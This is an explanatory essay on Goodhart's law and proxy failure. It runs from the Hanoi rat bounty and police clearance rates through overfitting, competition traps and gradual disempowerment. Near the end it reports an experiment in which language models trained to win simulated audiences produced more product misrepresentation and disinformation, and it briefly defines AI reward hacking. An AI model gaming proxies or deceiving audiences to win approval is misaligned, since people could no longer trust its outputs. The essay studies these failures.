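# Is optimisation pressure the common root of social and technical failures?

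## The question and the terms it needs

Optimisation pressure is the strength with which rewards, selection or search push a quantity upwards. Bonuses for good test results put this pressure on teachers, ranking formulas put it on people who post videos, and training puts it on AI systems. The quantity is usually a stand-in for something harder to measure, and under enough pressure it can rise even if the thing people wanted does not improve. Economists, social scientists and AI researchers have each described this in their fields. Some writers conclude that optimisation pressure is the common source of a wide range of social and technical failures, and others disagree.

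### The Hanoi rat bounty

In the 1890s the French colonial government of Hanoi built modern sewers. Brown rats from China, arriving on ships and trains, settled in them and began to climb out of the toilets of French houses. Bubonic plague was spreading along the same routes, and French researchers had recently discovered that rat fleas carry it. The sewer workers refused to hunt rats underground and went on strike, the historian Michael Vann told Franceschini in *The Great Hanoi Rat Hunt*, an interview about Vann's 2018 book of the same title. The city then offered the public a few cents per rat. It took tails as proof because officials did not want thousands of carcasses arriving at city hall, as Vann explained to Gilbert in *Interview with Michael G. Vann* (2018).

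People handed in tails by the thousand. After about three months the authorities noticed live rats without tails just outside the city, and then found villages where people bred rats, cut off their tails and released them to breed again. Smugglers also brought in rats from all over Tonkin, or northern Vietnam.

A *goal* is the outcome that a person, institution or designer wants, which here was fewer rats and so less plague. The French could not count live rats in a sewer, so they paid for tails as a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for the goal. The city government was the *regulator*, the party that rewards or selects by the proxy. The rat catchers were the *agents*, meaning whoever or whatever the regulator rewards or selects, which can include companies and computer programs. The payment created the optimisation pressure. A higher price per tail would have given people more reason to breed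 rats or fetch them from further away.

*Proxy failure* occurs when a regulator rewards or selects agents by a proxy and the proxy diverges from its goal. In closed proxy failure, the proxy gets worse because agents optimise it. The rat farms are a clear example, since nobody would have bred rats for their tails if the tails had been worthless. In open proxy failure, the proxy was poor from the start for other reasons. The tail count would have had some of this fault even if every catcher had been honest, because it recorded deaths, which do not show how many animals survive in a species that breeds quickly.

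The documents support some parts of this story better than others. In 1995 Vann opened a file called "Destruction of Animals in the City" in the French colonial archives at Aix-en-Provence. It held about a hundred identical forms recording how many rats were killed each day in two districts of Hanoi between April and July 1902. The totals began at a few hundred, often ran between 7,000 and 14,000, passed 20,000 on the worst day and then dwindled to zero on the last page. Nothing in the file explained them. Vann told Gilbert that he filled out the story from memoirs, medical records and other archives, and that he took about six years to reach the part about the farms. The evidence for the farms and the smuggling is therefore a historian's reconstruction from scattered sources, which is respectable but less direct than the daily forms.

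Vann's retellings also disagree about whether the recorded kills came before or after the bounty. On Freakonomics, an American radio programme about economics, he read out some of the figures (7,442 rats on 19 May and 20,114 on 12 June), and the programme attributed them to exterminators whom the French had hired before there was any bounty. In the interview with Franceschini, the workers strike first, and the bounty then leads to hundreds of thousands of reported kills. If hired exterminators killed the rats, the steep rise in the spring of 1902 reflects their work and has no bearing on fraud. If the forms count tails handed in for the bounty, an unknown share came from rat farms.

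A larger gap is that none of these accounts gives a figure for the living rats. *Freakonomics* presented Hanoi as a case of the "cobra effect", its name for a scheme that makes its own problem worse, and that is a much bolder claim than the evidence allows. It amounts to the strong version of Goodhart's law: the claim that pushing a proxy far enough makes the goal worse than if nothing had been done. Hanoi may have ended up with more rats than it would have had without the bounty, or with fewer. What Vann's research does support is that tails stopped being a good guide to progress against the rats. (The cobra story itself, about a bounty on snakes in colonial Delhi, is on weaker ground still: Unintended Consequences' *The Cobra Effect Redesigned* reports a search for original documents that turned up none.)

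### From a remark about money to a general law

The best-known name for the problem comes from monetary policy. In the early 1970s central banks wanted to control inflation indirectly, by steering another quantity. Many chose a monetary aggregate, a total such as cash plus bank deposits. Each country tended to pick the aggregate that had until then had the most stable relationship with nominal incomes (incomes not adjusted for inflation). By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down.

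The economist Charles Goodhart, who worked at the Bank of England, thought that the shocks of 1973 and 1974, including the oil crisis and property crash, could explain some of this. But he was struck that the breakdown looked most extreme for the aggregates that central banks had chosen as targets. At a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney that year, he offered the law that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...". *Goodhart's law* (2018), a first-person account that a blog on central banking reposted without naming its origin, has him calling this a "humorous, throwaway line" that was based on only limited observation and that he had not expected anyone to use seriously.

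The same account gives two reasons why the law might hold. First, people whose behaviour a target is meant to control gain an incentive to adjust that behaviour to meet it. Goodhart credits the core of this idea to the Lucas critique, the economist Robert Lucas's argument that people respond to a change of policy, which makes predictions based on their past behaviour unreliable. Second, the authorities who set a target like to show success, so they may ignore manipulation of the result when they see it. This second reason attributes part of the failure to the regulator, which popular versions of the law mostly leave out.

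Most people know Goodhart's law in words other than his. Hoskin (1996), in *The 'awful idea of accountability'*, wrote that "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure" and treated this as a consequence of modern accountability as such. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern (1997), in *'Improving ratings'*, a paper on the auditing of British universities, wrote the sentence that people now usually credit to Goodhart: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Her example was the upper second-class degree. The more universities and students come to expect one, the less anyone can learn from it about how a particular student compares with the rest.

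In Strathern's popular wording the measure itself goes bad, whereas Goodhart's original concerns the breakdown of a regularity, a relationship between two quantities such as the money supply and incomes. The money supply figure can still be accurate after that relationship breaks down. Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, adds that the regularity can be real and still depend on the institutions in place when the data were collected, so that a new policy removes the conditions it relied on. Goodhart's version is arguably more exact for Hanoi, since the clerks may have counted the tails correctly to the last day while the relationship between tails and rats in the sewers broke down.

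The two sentences also differ on whether the effect comes in degrees. Goodhart's uses the words "pressure" and "tend to", and pressure can be light or heavy, whereas a measure seems either to have become a target or not. Anyone who hopes to fix such failures by reducing the pressure needs Goodhart's idea, because reducing it would not help if every target ruined its measure equally. Neither sentence goes as far as the strong version, because a measure can lose all its value as information while the goal stays where it was or even improves a little.

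The American psychologist Donald Campbell arrived at a similar law through the evaluation of government programmes. *Assessing the impact of planned social change* (Campbell, 1979) argues that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more it will distort the process it is meant to monitor. The distortion of the process is Campbell's addition to Goodhart. He illustrates both effects with American police departments that were under pressure over their clearance rate, the proportion of crimes they solved. Officers could raise the rate by not recording complaints until they had solved them, which corrupted the statistic. They could also raise it through plea bargaining, which distorted justice as well, because a burglar who confessed to many old unsolved burglaries could get a lighter sentence than one who confessed to few.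 The sociologist Jerome Skolnick, whose fieldwork Campbell drew on, believed that some of these confessions were false.

Campbell admitted that his evidence was mostly anecdotal. In his best example, people in Chicago trusted the census but not the vote totals, even though vote counting had elaborate safeguards and the census had few. He thought this was because votes decided who got jobs, money and power, while until recently hardly anyone had used the census for political decisions. People have since come to use the name "Goodhart's law" for all of this and more, and *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes several failure modes under it.

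### Three strengths of the claim

The claim that schools, markets and AI systems fail "for the same reason" can mean any of three things, and much of the disagreement comes from people switching between these meanings.

The weakest claim is that the failures have a *shared pattern*, in which the proxy went up and the goal did not. Establishing this requires a measurement of the goal that does not depend on the proxy, for every case on the list. That is a fairly modest requirement, but the Hanoi case does not meet it because there is no count of the rats.

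A *shared mechanism* is the stronger claim that the failures work in the same way. In proxy failure, the proxy would first track the goal reasonably well. Then a reward or selection rule would be introduced, agents would respond to it, and their response would move the proxy without moving the goal. Because resemblance is no evidence of a shared mechanism, one has to follow these steps in each case, check that the proxy diverged from the goal after the reward was introduced, and, if possible, compare the rewarded measure with a similar unrewarded one. Goodhart compares targeted with untargeted aggregates in this way, and Campbell compares votes with the census, although both comparisons are rough.

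The strongest claim is that the failures have a *common root*, meaning that one cause produces most of them and weakening it would reduce them all. No number of case histories can settle this, because people collect cases that fit. Supporting the claim requires evidence that failures shrink in several fields when somebody lowers the pressure and leaves other things roughly unchanged. The claim would be refuted if a large class of failures persisted after the pressure dropped, but not by a few exceptions, since it is only about most failures.

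Two failures can show the same pattern without sharing a root. Suppose an office holds a weight-loss contest with a cash prize, and entrants weigh themselves at home. One entrant's scale has a worn spring and starts to read two kilos light. Another entrant drinks nothing for a day before the final weigh-in. Both report a lower weight and neither has lost any fat, so the pattern is the same. If the office cancelled the prize, the second entrant would go back to drinking water, but the first one's scale would still read light. The prize caused only the second bad reading, so the two have no common root.

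In the summer of 2007, Fort Benning, a US Army base in Georgia, offered hunters $40 for the tail of each wild pig. Freakonomics sent the producer Katherine Wells there to look into the results. Robert Holtfreter, an Auburn University researcher tracking the pigs, estimated that there were about 1,000 when the bounty began. A year and a half later, hunters had reported killing more than that, yet his data showed that the population had grown. This pattern is better documented than the one in Hanoi, because someone was measuring the population that the bounty was meant to reduce.

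Some of the Hanoi mechanism seems to have been at work too. Hunters claimed more kills in some places than Holtfreter thought there could have been pigs, and a local meat processor told Wells that callers had asked him for spare tails. But hardly anyone she talked to thought the cheating was widespread, and buying tails would not explain why there were more live pigs. The programme had two other explanations for the increase: a drought was ending, so there was more food in the woods, and the base was giving hunters free cafeteria waste to use as bait. Hunters might shoot three or four pigs out of a group of fifteen or twenty and leave the others well fed. The drought was unrelated to the bounty. The bait was introduced with the bounty, but it would have fattened the pigs just as much if no hunter had cheated. Ending the payments would have stopped any trade in tails, but the rain would still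 have increased the food supply.

The Hanoi case also has more than one explanation, and the remaining terms come from the rival explanations. An *externality* is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction and is missing from its price. If a farmed rat had carried plague, it would have endangered neighbours who had no part in the sale of its tail. In a *collective-action trap*, each party does what is best for itself and all end up worse off. This would have happened if every household gained by breeding rats and the whole district then faced a higher risk of disease. *Reward hacking*, a term from AI research, means that an AI system scores well by a route its designers did not want, and the rat farm is a reasonable human analogy. Vann himself stressed the politics, telling Gilbert that the episode was one of Vietnamese people outwitting a colonial state with a weak hold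 on its own capital. On that reading, the problem was colonial rule, and people would probably have found a way round a better proxy too.

The failures in dispute are on a larger scale: schools and hospitals that chase their scores, social media that rank posts by engagement, markets where harm is profitable, the shortages of the Soviet planned economy, AI systems that misbehave, and some engineering accidents. One position attributes them to proxy failure, in which a regulator pushes hard for a better score on a measure and the measure stops tracking the goal it stood for. Another holds that competition itself is the root, since rivals in a collective-action trap have to give up whatever does not help them win, whether or not anyone chose a bad measure. A third holds that these failures have separate causes, which a single account hides.

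## The case for one mechanism: measures that fail under pressure

John, Caldwell and colleagues (2024) make the fullest argument that a single mechanism causes these failures, in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*. They list 24 examples of proxy failure, including school tests, body counts in the Vietnam War, search-engine rankings, animal courtship and drug addiction, and argue that all of them share the same causal structure. They present proxy failure as a risk of pursuing any goal in a complex system, but do not say that most social failures result from it.

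By "failure" they mean only that the proxy diverges from the goal, much as economists speak of market failure without meaning that a market has collapsed. A school where test scores rose by 20 per cent and real knowledge by 5 per cent would count as a failure. In their opening example, they claim more than divergence, writing that Hanoi's rat population surged when the bounty ended and breeders released their rats, but they give no count of living rats to support this.

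### Why regulators use proxies at all

John and colleagues think it is rarely possible to reward the goal itself instead of a measure of it, partly because regulators can only act on what they can observe and record. They call this the limit of *legibility*, a term they take from the anthropologist James C. Scott. Even with a perfect census of its rats, Hanoi would not have known whom to pay, because a fall in the total does not show who caused it. If the city had rewarded everyone, residents who caught nothing would have been paid too.

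Regulators also have limited foresight. A proxy would stay faithful in all circumstances only if the regulator anticipated everything agents might do and what would follow. The officials who chose rat tails as the measure would have had to foresee rat farms, smuggling, and whatever people tried next.

Regulators also have to choose. A university with more applicants than places must put them in order, and if it prefers Ann to Bob and Bob to Carol, consistency requires it to prefer Ann to Carol. Such an ordering amounts to a single score for each applicant. The score can draw on grades, interviews and references, so the argument does not assume a crude measure, but applicants still face one quantity that they can try to push up. (Replying to commentators, the authors accepted that a regulator can sometimes do better with several measures that conflict.)

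### How rewards separate the proxy from the goal

An imperfect proxy could stay equally imperfect for decades. John and colleagues argue that it comes under pressure to fail when two conditions hold together. First, the regulator's feedback has consequences for the agents, so that high scorers gain pay, rank, offspring or survival. Higher stakes mean more pressure. Second, the system is complex enough to contain many causal routes to the proxy that are at least partly independent of the goal.

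They draw this as a diagram in which some causes raise only the goal, some raise only the proxy, and some raise both. The regulator rewards the proxy to get more of what raises both. But agents gain from anything that raises the proxy, so they also do more of what raises the proxy alone, and they may divert time or money to it from activities that serve only the goal.

In an invented example, a teacher has ten hours a week. An hour of good lessons adds two units of learning and one point on the test. An hour of open-ended projects adds two units of learning and no points. An hour of drilling on old test papers adds three points and no learning. The teacher begins with six hours of lessons and four of projects, which gives 20 units of learning and 6 points. When the school introduces a bonus for points, the teacher changes to five hours of lessons and five of drilling. The class now gets 10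 units of learning and 20 points, so learning has halved while the score has more than tripled.

Suppose the same teacher had been idle for those four hours instead of working on projects, and the bonus led to eight hours of lessons and two of drilling. Points would rise from 6 to 14 and learning from 12 to 16. Drilling would still make the score a worse guide to learning, but the pupils would be better off. So the mechanism can operate fully without producing the strong version of Goodhart's law, and whether it does harm depends on what the agents were doing before.

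The argument depends heavily on the assumption that shortcuts are easier for agents than real improvement. If the easiest way to raise the score were also the best way to teach, pressure to raise it would improve teaching. John and colleagues say that actions which raise only the proxy "often seem to be cheaper", and cite Vann's history of Hanoi and a study of scientific practice. They also expect that in more complex systems, the best way to raise the proxy is less likely to be the best way to serve the goal, but they acknowledge that nobody has rigorously tested this.

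In support, they argue that a regulator chooses a proxy that works in the conditions it knows, which are few compared with those that could arise. Random change alone would eventually produce conditions in which the proxy misleads. Rewards speed this up because agents search for conditions in which the proxy is easy to raise, as Hanoi's rat breeders did.

### Failure without anyone cheating

Neither of the two conditions involves intentions, although the word "gaming" suggests deliberate cheating. John and colleagues use examples from biology and neuroscience to argue that proxies can fail without anyone cheating.

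In many bird and fish species, females prefer redder males. The red often comes from carotenoids, pigments that many biologists regard as a reliable sign of good condition, either because they take up resources the animal needs elsewhere or because they are tied to its metabolism. Here the females are the regulator, the males are the agents, redness is the proxy and healthy offspring are the goal. Some male fish, however, have evolved to make a different red pigment that may take fewer resources, and some male birds have feather structures that trap light and make them look more colourful without extra pigment. Females cannot always tell the difference. Males that looked redder left more offspring, so these traits spread without any male planning it.

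Biologists disagree about how common such deception is. Many expect natural selection to remove unreliable signals in the long run, while others, following Darwin, think a preference for a trait can persist even if the trait indicates nothing about fitness. The authors attribute goals to birds and other animals as a convenient shorthand, and they accept that whether a case counts as failure depends on whose goal one picks.

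In their account of addiction, the goal is the person's wellbeing and the regulator is a brain circuit that sets priorities among possible actions. The agents are patterns of neural activity that represent those actions and compete for attention and energy. The proxy is dopamine, a chemical signal that works as a running estimate of how valuable something is. Normally, an unexpected reward triggers a burst of dopamine, which strengthens the connections behind the action that led to the reward and makes that action more likely next time. An addictive drug triggers the signal directly, whether or not anything good has happened, so the connections behind drug use grow stronger. The brain also becomes less sensitive to dopamine. The person needs larger doses and loses interest in other activities, and their health and relationships suffer.

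Neural activity cannot scheme, so the case supports the claim that failure doesn't require anyone to cheat. It fits the rest of the account less neatly, because the drug distorts the signal at the first dose, before feedback has had time to work. The feedback then makes matters worse. The authors add that childhood experience, self-control, law and custom all affect who becomes addicted. They believe they are the first to describe addiction in this way, though the neuroscience they rely on was already well established.

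The examples share a causal diagram, but there is not yet a theory that predicts how far a given proxy will diverge from its goal. John and colleagues concede that the formal models are "highly domain specific". Economists, for instance, model employees who respond rationally to a contract, while biologists model signals under natural selection. John and colleagues say it is unclear how such models relate or what a formal model of the common mechanism would look like. They also doubt whether the usual method of solving for a stable equilibrium suits a process in which agents keep finding new shortcuts.

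### What holds failure back

Optimisation pressure pushes measures towards failure but does not guarantee it. Some proxies are hard to fake because they depend directly on the goal. Others can stay informative even when they inflate. If every candidate's mark rises by ten, for example, the order of candidates is unchanged. A regulator may also be able to tolerate a fair amount of error.

The restraint that John and colleagues stress most is selection acting on the regulator. A female that often picks unhealthy males with bright colours leaves fewer surviving young, so her preference tends to die out. In their business example, a company that wants profit judges its sales department by revenue, and the department judges its staff by how many telephone calls they make. Staff can make more calls by cutting each one short, which loses sales. The fall in revenue gives the head of sales a reason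 to change the measure, and if nobody changes it the company may go bankrupt. John and colleagues call this restraint from above a *proxy cascade*. They expect the worst and longest-lasting failures where little threatens the regulator, as in some public institutions and in economies without markets.

But a cascade protects only the goal at the top. Bankruptcy keeps a company's internal measures roughly in line with profit, but profit is itself a proxy for what benefits the public, and it leaves out externalities such as pollution. John and colleagues recognise this and add that a company can make money from failures lower down, for example by selling processed food that disrupts the signals between gut and brain.

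Selection on the regulator can also keep a poor proxy in place. Princeton University tried to stop grade inflation, but other universities did not follow, students began to rank Princeton lower, and it gave up the policy. The paper compares this with a peahen that prefers short tails. Her sons would inherit short tails and other peahens would reject them, so the preference for long tails could survive even if long tails did not indicate health.

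When regulators do respond, the result may be an arms race, which the authors call the *proxy treadmill*. Mothers' bodies once relied on a hormone in early pregnancy as a sign that the embryo was viable. Embryos evolved a hormone that mimics it, mothers' bodies came to require more of it, and after what appear to have been several such rounds, human embryos produce very large quantities. The authors see the same escalation in exam grades and academic publication counts. The proxy may never fail completely in such a race, but both sides put more and more resources into it.

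### Social failures as overfitting

The machine-learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein took a similar position in a 2022 essay. He argued that failures in schools, politics and markets resemble *overfitting*, in which a statistical model matches the examples it learned from so closely that it does badly on new ones.

Suppose a seedling grows one centimetre a day. A gardener measures it on each of the first four days, is half a centimetre out every time, and writes down 1.5, 1.5, 3.5 and 3.5 centimetres. She wants to predict its height on day five, which will be 5 centimetres. If she takes the average of her readings, she predicts 2.5 and is 2.5 centimetres out. The straight line that best fits the readings misses them by up to 0.6 centimetres but predicts 4.5, which is only half a centimetre out. A cubic, which is a more flexible curve, passes exactly through all four readings but predicts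 a height of minus 2.5 centimetres on day five.

Here the fit to the readings is the proxy and accuracy on a new day is the goal. The proxy improved at each step. The goal improved and then got much worse, ending with an error three times as large as the crude average gave. Sohl-Dickstein introduced the name "strong version of Goodhart's law" for this last stage, because "overfitting" strictly means only that the proxy has improved more than the goal. He thought that the same thing happens to societies as they become more efficient, and gave these examples:

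| Goal | Proxy | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| Well-educated children | Standardised test results | Narrow teaching to the test |
| Scientific progress | Cash bonuses per publication | Wrong or trivial results, paper mills |
| A life well lived | Activity in the brain's reward pathway | Addiction, hours lost to social media |
| A healthy population | Access to nutrient-rich food | Obesity |
| Leaders who serve the public | Leaders with the most support | Leaders skilled mainly at swaying opinion |
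| An informed, engaged public | Ease of finding and sharing ideas | Conspiracy theories, tribalism |
| Labour and resources going where society needs them | Capitalism | Extreme inequality and poverty |
| Wealth for a paperclip company's owners | Paperclips made by an AI-run factory | The solar system, owners included, turned into paperclips |

He called the examples "possibly facile" and offered no measurements for any of them. Several fit loosely, since capitalism is a way of organising an economy and not a measure, and the paperclip factory is a thought experiment. Showing the strong version in education would require evidence that children learned less than they would have without the tests, and "narrow teaching" does not establish that.

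The analogy also lacks agents like the rat catchers in Hanoi, who changed what a tail meant. The gardener's readings stay the same while she tries out curves, and her curves don't affect how the seedling grows. John and colleagues, discussing the failure modes that Manheim and Garrabrant distinguished, separate errors of inference, where the world stays the same and only the conclusion is wrong, from cases in which using the proxy changes the world. Overfitting is an error of inference. They argue that it still fits their general mechanism once somebody acts on the wrong conclusion. This is reasonable, but it makes the shared mechanism more abstract.

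Very large models raise a further difficulty, which Sohl-Dickstein partly anticipated. In a small demonstration, he fitted three models to the same ten points. The model with four parameters, or adjustable numbers, could not hit every point but followed them smoothly. The one with ten parameters hit every point but swung to extremes elsewhere. The one with 10,000 parameters hit every point and was smooth in between. Researchers have found the same pattern, known as double descent, in large neural networks. As a model grows, its errors on new cases can rise until it is just big enough to fit all its training examples, and then fall again.

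If social failures were overfitting, a much more powerful optimiser would sometimes cure them. Sohl-Dickstein listed greater capability among the possible remedies, but he thought it a terrible idea to fix institutions by blindly making them better at pursuing the wrong goals. He was right to depart from his analogy there, because a larger model can cope with few or noisy examples but cannot make up for examples of the wrong thing. If the gardener's ruler were marked in the wrong units, no curve, however complex, would give her the true height. Critics of school testing usually complain that the tests measure the wrong thing, or too little of the right one. The good results of very large models give no reason to think that pushing schools harder to raise scores on such tests would help.

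### From single measures to whole economies

Oliver Braganza, who co-wrote the 2024 article, had already applied the idea to society at large. In *Proxyeconomics, the inevitable corruption of proxy-based competition* (2019), he argues that a society that maintains a competition to serve an abstract goal has to rank the competitors by a proxy. Researchers are ranked by their publications, hospitals by patient numbers and profit, political parties by votes, and companies by profit. He calls a system a *proxy-economy* when a large share of its work and resources goes into the proxy without furthering the goal. People might not notice, since they also use the proxy to check how well the system is doing. Braganza thinks there is a strong case that rich economies as a whole have become mostly proxy-oriented.

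His evidence is that wellbeing rises with the logarithm of income, while an economy's material footprint rises in proportion to income. Going from $10,000 per person to $20,000 would therefore improve wellbeing as much as going from $50,000 to $100,000, but the second doubling would add five times as much to the footprint. This is a good reason to doubt that income adequately measures wellbeing in rich countries, but it does not show that targeting income made it a worse measure. Extra money would probably matter less to people who already had plenty even if no government had ever set a growth target.

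In a commentary published with the 2024 article, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues offered an even broader version. They speculated that societies that unite around a single global proxy may tend to destroy themselves, and that this might explain why no extraterrestrial civilisation has contacted us. John and colleagues declined to comment on the idea, except to say that it showed how far the subject might reach.

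Braganza's more specific contribution is a computer simulation. He represents the quality of a proxy as the angle between the direction that raises the proxy and the direction that raises the goal. The information in the proxy is the cosine of that angle:

*i* = cos(angle)

At 0 degrees *i* is 1, and work aimed only at the proxy serves the goal fully. At 60 degrees *i* is 0.5, so such work is half as useful to the goal. At 90 degrees it contributes nothing, and at 120 degrees, where *i* is −0.5, it does harm. The strong version of Goodhart's law holds only above 90 degrees, and Braganza presumes that most real proxies have smaller angles.

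Simulated professionals then compete over many rounds. Each has some talent, a way of working that leans towards the proxy or the goal, and a conscience, meaning an incentive to serve the goal for its own sake. In each round they adjust their effort in response to everyone else's scores. At the fiercest setting Braganza describes, only the top tenth count as winners. Some of the losers then leave the profession, and newcomers who have learned the winners' ways of working, with small variations, replace them. Proxy-oriented practices can therefore spread even if no individual decides to become more cynical. This may explain what Braganza calls *lock-in*, where people inside a system openly acknowledge its faults and say that competition prevents them from acting differently.

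In the 2019 version, the system settles at a fairly stable level of corruption that depends on the information in the proxy and the strength of conscience. Braganza (2022), in *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution*, reports that conscience can hold back an evolutionary pressure that would otherwise make practices fully proxy-oriented. This result is milder than the word "inevitable" in the earlier title suggests. It also depends on how much conscience Braganza gives his agents, and a simulation cannot measure how much real doctors or scientists have.

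In the simulation, corruption requires both competition and a faulty measure. At an angle of zero, anything that raised the proxy would also raise the goal, so even the fiercest competition could not corrupt the measure. But the 2019 model leaves out losses that fall outside both the proxy and the goal, such as lost leisure, which is Braganza's example. If every competitor gave up evenings and weekends to keep the same rank, all of them could end up worse off even under a perfect measure.

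## The case for competition as the root

A second explanation attributes these failures to a single cause, competition. Rivals fall into a collective-action trap, giving up rest, safety or honesty because those who keep them lose to those who don't.

### A race between two bakeries

Suppose two family bakeries share a street and together make €1,000 profit a week, however many days they open. They split the profit equally unless only one opens on Sundays, in which case that bakery takes €200 of the other's share. Each family values a free Sunday at €100. The table shows the first family's weekly total, then the second's, counting both profit and the value of a free Sunday.

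| | Second closes on Sunday | Second opens on Sunday |
|---|---|---|
| First closes on Sunday | €600, €600 | €400, €700 |
| First opens on Sunday | €700, €400 | €500, €500 |

If the second family closes its bakery, the first gets €600 by closing and €700 by opening. If the second opens, the first gets €400 by closing and €500 by opening. Opening is better either way, and the second family faces the same choice. Both therefore open and get €500 each, although each would have got €600 if both had closed.

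The totals include the families' rest as well as their money, so no measure misled anyone here. Each family gets the best result it can, given what the other does. The failure comes from a conflict between the two families' goals, whereas in Hanoi it came from a mismatch between a goal and its measure.

A trap for competitors can benefit everyone else. If competition forces bakeries to open on Sundays, customers can buy bread that day, and a price war usually benefits outsiders too. Such a trap is a failure for society only if outsiders gain less than the competitors lose.

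A €150 fine for Sunday opening would end the race. Against a closed rival, a family would make €550 by opening and €600 by staying closed. Against an open rival, it would make €350 by opening and €400 by staying closed. Weaker competition would also end the race. If customers were so loyal that opening alone took only €50 from the rival, neither family would give up a Sunday worth €100.

### From bakeries to civilisation

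The psychiatrist Scott Alexander made the best-known case for this view in *Meditations on Moloch*, a 2014 essay on his blog. He took the name Moloch from a poem by Allen Ginsberg and used it for the process that leaves societies with things nobody in them wants. His 14 examples include arms races, sweatshops and cancer.

In one example, rats arrive on an island with plenty of food and spend their spare time making art. Their numbers grow until food runs short. One group then gives up art to search for food, and in each generation its members die at a lower rate than the other rats. Eventually no rats make art, although none of them decided that art was worthless.

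Alexander thought four things hold such races back: spare resources, physical limits, the need to please customers and voters, and coordination through laws or customs. He expected technology to weaken all of them. As a way out, he proposed a superintelligent AI that shared human values and was powerful enough to suppress all competition.

But his essay relies on more than competition. A coffee plantation that has to attract customers and workers will offer decent coffee and tolerable wages. If the owner discovers a pesticide that raises the yield but makes customers sick without their knowing why, the owner can profit by using it. Competition makes this more likely, but the harm also depends on a proxy failure, a gap between what customers buy and what is good for them.

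The economist Robert Frank gave the argument a narrower and more testable form. *Positional Externalities Cause Large and Preventable Welfare Losses* (Frank, 2005) considers people who care about both how much they have and how it compares with what others have. The argument requires that they care more about rank for some goods than for others. They then spend too much on *positional goods*, where rank matters most, and too little on everything else.

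Frank usually illustrates his argument with two imaginary choices. Most people say they would rather have a 3,000-square-foot house where others have 2,000 than a 4,000-square-foot house where others have 6,000. But most would rather have four weeks' holiday when others get six than two weeks when others get one. People with these preferences will work longer to afford a bigger house. When everyone does this, their houses rank as they did before and they all have less free time. In *Should public policy respond to positional externalities?* (2008), Frank compares this to a military arms race and proposes a remedy modelled on pollution charges.

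Kashdan and Klein object that the case rests on several shaky assumptions, including that leisure is much less positional than the goods Frank would tax. This assumption is the right one to question, because if people envied each other's holidays as much as their houses, working longer would lower their rank in holidays while raising it in houses, and there would be no clear reason for a race towards bigger houses. People's answers to hypothetical choices are fairly weak evidence that leisure is less positional.

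Daniel Schmachtenberger, who writes about threats to civilisation, makes the widest claim. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Episode 7*, he attributes all possible catastrophic risks to common "generator functions", underlying processes that keep producing new crises. One of them, according to *Solving The Generator Functions Of Existential Risk* on his website Civilization Emerging, is rivalry multiplied by exponential technology. People have always harmed each other in win-lose contests, and on this view technology increases the damage until a contest could end civilisation.

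The same page names a second generator, which is engineered systems that consume the natural systems they depend on and become more fragile. Civilization Emerging's *Critical Factors* adds other causes, such as broken feedback loops and short-term decision-making, and softens "all" to "[almost] all". Schmachtenberger therefore holds that a few causes, rivalry prominent among them, produce many crises at once. This claim is hard to refute because the list of causes can grow.

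### Whether it is the same pressure

Both single explanations involve optimisation pressure. Customers who switch bakeries reward Sunday opening, much as Hanoi's bounty rewarded the supply of tails. But either failure can occur without the other. A rat catcher with no competitors would still have gained by breeding rats, and the bakers lose their Sundays even though their totals count everything they care about.

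The bakeries count as a proxy failure only if we drop most of what made proxy failure a specific mechanism. The families' joint welfare would be the goal and each family's own welfare the proxy, but nobody chose that proxy, and no regulator rewards the families according to it in the hope of improving their joint welfare.

Some failures do combine a faulty measure with several parties. Manheim (2018), in *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, gives a model in which a measure tracks the goal up to a threshold, and pushing it any higher harms the goal. No agent can cross the threshold alone, but together they can. If the threshold is 10 and each agent can add 4, two agents reach only 8, but three reach 12. The agents need not be rivals. Manheim notes that agents with closely related goals can make such failures worse even when those goals are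 aligned, because none anticipates what the others will do.

Optimisation pressure is thus common to both of the main examples, and lowering it would help in each. A smaller bounty would have made rat farming less attractive, and more loyal customers would let the bakers close on Sundays. This is some support for a common root. But a remedy aimed at the particular fault can work while the pressure stays high. The fine on Sunday opening leaves the bakers competing as hard as ever on the other six days, and the same reward could have been paid for a better measure of rat control.

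### Recent versions about AI

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) applies the competition argument to whole societies. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they need people to function. Workers receive about 60 per cent of US national income, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI systems can do this work better or more cheaply, companies that keep people in charge will lose to companies that don't, and states will face the same pressure from other states. People would then lose their wages, and with them much of their influence as consumers and citizens.

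This could happen even if every AI system did what its owner asked, and institutions would not necessarily correct one another. If a government taxed AI profits to support people who no longer worked, they would depend on it for income, but it would no longer need their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with states that live on oil revenue and can therefore be less responsive to their citizens.

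The argument depends largely, but not entirely, on competition. Governments may also want AI officials because AI would not take bribes or challenge authority, and a world government with no rivals would still have these reasons. People may want AI companions because they are patient and affectionate. The argument is a forecast supported by historical comparisons, and *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that scenarios of this kind assume uninterrupted progress in AI.

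*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) reports an experiment in which two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news articles. A model wrote two versions of each message, and an audience of 20 simulated people, all run on GPT-4o mini, chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model on the version most of the audience preferred. In the variant shown below, they also trained it to predict the audience's comments. Finally, they used GPT-4o to look for harmful content in messages written for 1,024 new items per task. The table gives the percentage it flagged.

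| Behaviour | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresenting a product | 0.91 | 1.27 | 2.28 | 2.60 |
| Populist campaign rhetoric | 26.69 | 29.87 | 23.02 | 24.97 |
| Campaign disinformation | 5.70 | 7.23 | 5.08 | 6.41 |
| Encouraging unsafe behaviour on social media | 1.60 | 1.86 | 0.98 | 1.37 |
| Social media disinformation | 1.66 | 4.79 | 7.78 | 5.53 |

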